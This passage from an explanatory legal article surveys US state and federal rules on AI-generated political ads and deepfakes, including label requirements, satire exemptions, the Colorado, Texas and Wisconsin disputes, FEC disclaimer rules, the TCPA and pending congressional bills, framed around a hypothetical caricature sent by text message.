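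Nobody has shown how the Schwarze picture was made, and Colorado has a useful rule for that problem. Under *8 Colo. Code Regs. § 1505-6-25*, once the state initially finds a potential violation, it can presume that the sender used AI unless the sender provides substantial evidence of how the item was made. The rule would have been little help against an unknown sender, because the state would have nobody to ask.

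### Where a caricature might need a label

In March 2026, Tennessee passed a broader rule that requires a disclaimer on political ads made "entirely or partially" with generative AI. State and Federal Communications (2026) mentions no requirement that the ad look real. If a mass text counts as a political ad, the rule would require a label on an AI-generated cartoon of Schwarze with Haley but not on a hand-drawn one.

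Florida's section 106.145 also has no reasonable-person test. It requires a label on AI-made content in a political ad if the content "appears to depict a real person performing an action that did not actually occur" and its maker intended to injure a candidate. A regulator could argue that a recognizable cartoon of Schwarze hugging Haley fits that description. The sender would reply that a cartoon does not appear to show a real event. But Florida's campaign chapter is written mainly for state and local offices, so the comparison works best if we imagine Schwarze running for the legislature.

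Wisconsin's disclosure law also depends on the use of generative AI, but it covers only audio and video, so the Schwarze picture would not have needed a label there.

Rules like Tennessee's are easier for a campaign to apply, because it knows whether it used AI but can only guess how real a picture will look to a stranger. However, they require warnings on AI-generated cartoons that fool nobody, and not on a convincing composite made in ordinary photo-editing software. Minnesota's law instead depends mainly on how realistic the image looks.

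### Colorado's fake cashier

A Colorado case has tested what happens when an unrealistic scene has an inadequate label. In June 2026 the Independence Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a 45-second AI-generated video of Cathy Kipp, a Democratic state senator. It showed her as a grocery cashier who refuses to give a customer change because management is keeping it for education. The institute opposed Proposition NN, a ballot measure to let the state keep more tax revenue for schools, and Kipp had sponsored the bill that put it on the ballot.

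The video did carry a label in small text, which read "AI generated content because who gets a human cashier these days?" and appeared for about three seconds. Colorado requires a plainer sentence, in text about the size of the other words on the screen, and information about the AI tool in the file's metadata. Kipp was running for reelection, so the law treated her as a candidate. Wilson (2026) reported in *State Senator Tests Colorado’s ‘Deepfake Disclosure’ Law* that she filed a complaint on 5 August, exactly 90 days before the general election. It was the first complaint filed within the law's time limits.

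In late November, Focal News' *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026) reported that the hearing officer, Macon Cowles, had found the label too small and too brief but dismissed Kipp's complaint because the law exempts satire and parody. The state's Elections Division had sided with Kipp, arguing that the video was political advocacy and did not parody anything identifiable she had said or done. The institute replied that no reasonable person would take the scene for real. Kipp cannot refile the complaint. Two other deepfake complaints were still awaiting review.

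The Colorado statute does not define satire or parody, so Cowles had to decide what the words covered. His ruling would help a sender whose picture was an obvious joke about Schwarze. It would help less if the picture was drawn as a caricature but made no joke, because a satire exemption depends on a picture's purpose as well as its appearance. That sender would do better to argue that the picture never appeared authentic.

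### The complaint against Dan Patrick in Texas

In September 2026 the campaign of Dan Patrick, the Republican lieutenant governor of Texas, posted two ads with AI-generated videos of his Democratic opponent, state representative Vikki Goodwin. One showed her at a football game in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas". Goodwin filed a criminal complaint with the Travis County sheriff on 19 September and swore in an affidavit that she had never done or said what the videos showed. The ads came down from Patrick's X account the next day, according to *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads* (Leggio, 2026).

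The main dispute is over when the Texas ban began. Texas bans these videos within 30 days of an election, and Patrick's spokesman said the campaign had not distributed any in that period. If the 30 days are counted back from 3 November, the ban began on 4 October. Goodwin counted instead from the start of early voting on 19 October, which put her complaint on the first day of the ban. The statute refers to "an election", and a court would be reluctant to extend a criminal law to an earlier date that the legislature did not mention. Her argument does make sense as policy, because a fake can influence people as soon as they can vote. Minnesota avoids this dispute by starting its absentee window when absentee voting opens.

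Patrick's spokesman also called the ads "an obvious parody" that no reasonable person could see differently. The Texas definition does not mention a reasonable person, but it does require that the video was "created with the intent to deceive", and someone making an obvious joke does not expect anyone to believe it. Goodwin's campaign said that deleting the ads looked like an admission of guilt. The deletion is weak evidence of guilt, since a cautious lawyer might have advised it anyway with 4 October approaching.

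There is no known charge against Patrick or ruling on the complaint. If prosecutors brought a case under this section, the defense could cite a Texas appeals court's 2023 decision that struck down the neighboring subsection, which covered campaign messages that misstate their source.

### A letter to Derrick Van Orden in Wisconsin

In western Wisconsin, Rep. Derrick Van Orden, a Republican, used AI videos against his Democratic challenger, Rebecca Cooke. One, made with the chatbot Grok, showed a woman who strongly resembled Cooke ordering "peasants" to vote for her and calling herself "the Anointed One". Van Orden's campaign said the video was satire and had an AI disclaimer directly below it (van Wagtendonk, 2026, *AI Deepfakes Hit Wisconsin’s Most Competitive Congressional Race*).

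Cooke's lawyers sent Van Orden a cease-and-desist letter on 30 September. They accused him of a pattern of misleading videos that "falsely attribute statements to Cooke" and singled out an August post in which an AI-generated Cooke said she wanted to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible". Walker reported that Van Orden answered with an AI video of a duck in a Democratic Socialists of America T-shirt yelling "cease and desist". No lawsuit over the videos has been found.

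A cease-and-desist letter is a lawyer's demand, not a court order, and little state law supported Cooke's. Wisconsin requires a label on campaign ads that use AI, but van Wagtendonk reports that the requirement does not cover social media content. Wisconsin also has an older ban on impersonating public officials, but it does little for Cooke, a challenger who holds no office. Her remaining option is a defamation claim, for which she would probably have to prove that viewers took the invented words as hers and that Van Orden knew they might.

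Candidates send such letters even where no deepfake law exists. In August, Jessica Bichler, a Democratic challenger in North Carolina, sent one to state senator Michael Lee over his AI-generated ads. A letter costs little and can attract news coverage, so it may be worth sending even if the candidate never intends to sue.

### Does a campaign text have to say who paid for it?

The Schwarze message concerned a US Senate race, so the rules of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, are relevant. Many campaign communications must include a disclaimer identifying who paid for them and, if a candidate did not pay, stating whether a candidate authorized them. This requirement does not depend on whether AI was used, and it applies to caricatures as well as photographs.

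Whether federal law requires a disclaimer on a text message depends on who sends it, who receives it, and what it says. A registered political committee must put a disclaimer on all its "public communications". Other people and groups need one mainly when they expressly urge voters to elect or defeat a candidate or ask for contributions. If a private person sent a text that only criticized Schwarze, federal law may not have required a disclaimer.

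The definition of a public communication includes mass mailings, telephone banks and other "general public political advertising", but it does not name text messages. A committee that texted every likely Republican voter would have trouble denying that it was advertising to the public, but it would have a better argument if it texted only the convention delegates, because a few thousand party activists are not obviously the general public.

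The message might also fall under an old exemption that lets bumper stickers, pins and similar small items go without a disclaimer. In 2002 the FEC told a company called Target Wireless that the exemption also covered short text ads, because phones at the time could display only about 160 characters. That reasoning fits the Schwarze message poorly, since a message with a picture attached has plenty of room for "Paid for by".

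The disclaimer question may matter more to Schwarze than the AI question. A disclaimer would have told recipients who was attacking him, and if the message lacked one, it could be in violation no matter how cartoonish the picture was.

### The federal ban on fraudulent misrepresentation

Federal law has long prohibited candidates for federal office, and their employees and agents, from fraudulently claiming to speak or act for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. A rival campaign that texted delegates a fake recording of Schwarze announcing his withdrawal would probably break this rule, because it would falsely present the text as coming from him.

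The federal ban concerns whom a sender claims to represent, not what a fake photograph shows its subject doing. The message criticized Schwarze, so it is unlikely that anyone thought he sent it. The ban also would not apply to a super PAC or a private person acting independently of any candidate.

Public Citizen petitioned the FEC in 2023 to write a rule applying the ban to deceptive AI ads. In September 2024 the commission declined and instead issued an interpretation that the ban applies whatever technology the sender uses. The commission said it would consider AI cases one at a time. The interpretation doesn't widen the ban to cover realistic fakes in general.

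Enforcement has been doubtful too. The FEC needs four votes to open an investigation, and it lost its quorum in the spring of 2025. Schwarze could have filed a complaint, but the commission could not have acted on it until the president and the Senate filled enough seats.

### Federal rules on political texts

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which requires consent before anyone uses an autodialer to text a mobile phone. Political campaigns are not exempt, and a recipient can sue for $500 a message. But in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court limited the definition of an autodialer to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. Campaigns usually text a stored list of voters or delegates, so the consent rule often does not apply to their texts.

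The rule also applies whether or not a message is true. After the fake Biden robocall, the FCC ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the same law, so callers generally need consent to use them. That ruling covers voice calls and would not affect a picture. The agency also proposed requiring AI disclosures on radio and television political ads, but not on texts.

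North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell recipients in the first text message if they are talking to a chatbot, according to Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. Nothing suggests that the Schwarze message came from a chatbot, and the chatbot rules do not require campaigns to label images.

### Bills in Congress

As of early October 2026, Congress had not set a federal standard for AI deepfakes in campaigns, Walker reported. The main proposal is the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota introduced in 2025 with bipartisan support. It would ban the knowing distribution of materially deceptive AI-generated media about federal candidates, with an exception for satire. Cooke endorsed the bill during her dispute with Van Orden. It will expire unless it passes before the current Congress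 ends on 3 January 2027.

The bill would probably not have covered the Schwarze picture as the legislators described it, because a caricature is not materially deceptive. An earlier bill, the Candidate Voice Fraud Prohibition Act, would not have covered it either. That bill applied only to deceptive AI-generated audio in paid political communications, according to a summary by the National Conference of State Legislatures.

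Congress has also considered stopping states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Public Citizen was still urging Congress in 2026 not to override state laws, and as of 5 December no federal statute overriding them had been found.

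The Federal Election Campaign Act, which is already in force, could limit state laws sooner. It overrides state law "with respect to election to Federal office", and the Eighth Circuit relied on it in *Weber v. Heaney* (1993) to strike down a Minnesota program that limited spending by congressional candidates. The FEC has read the clause as covering campaign finance but leaving states free to punish voting fraud and similar offenses. A state's AI label requirement for ads for US Senate candidates might face a stronger challenge than a ban on deceptive fakes, because federal law already regulates disclaimers on those ads. The sender of the Schwarze message could still have argued that the Act overrides section 609.771, and Minnesota would have answered that its ban punishes deception, which federal campaign finance rules mostly don't regulate.
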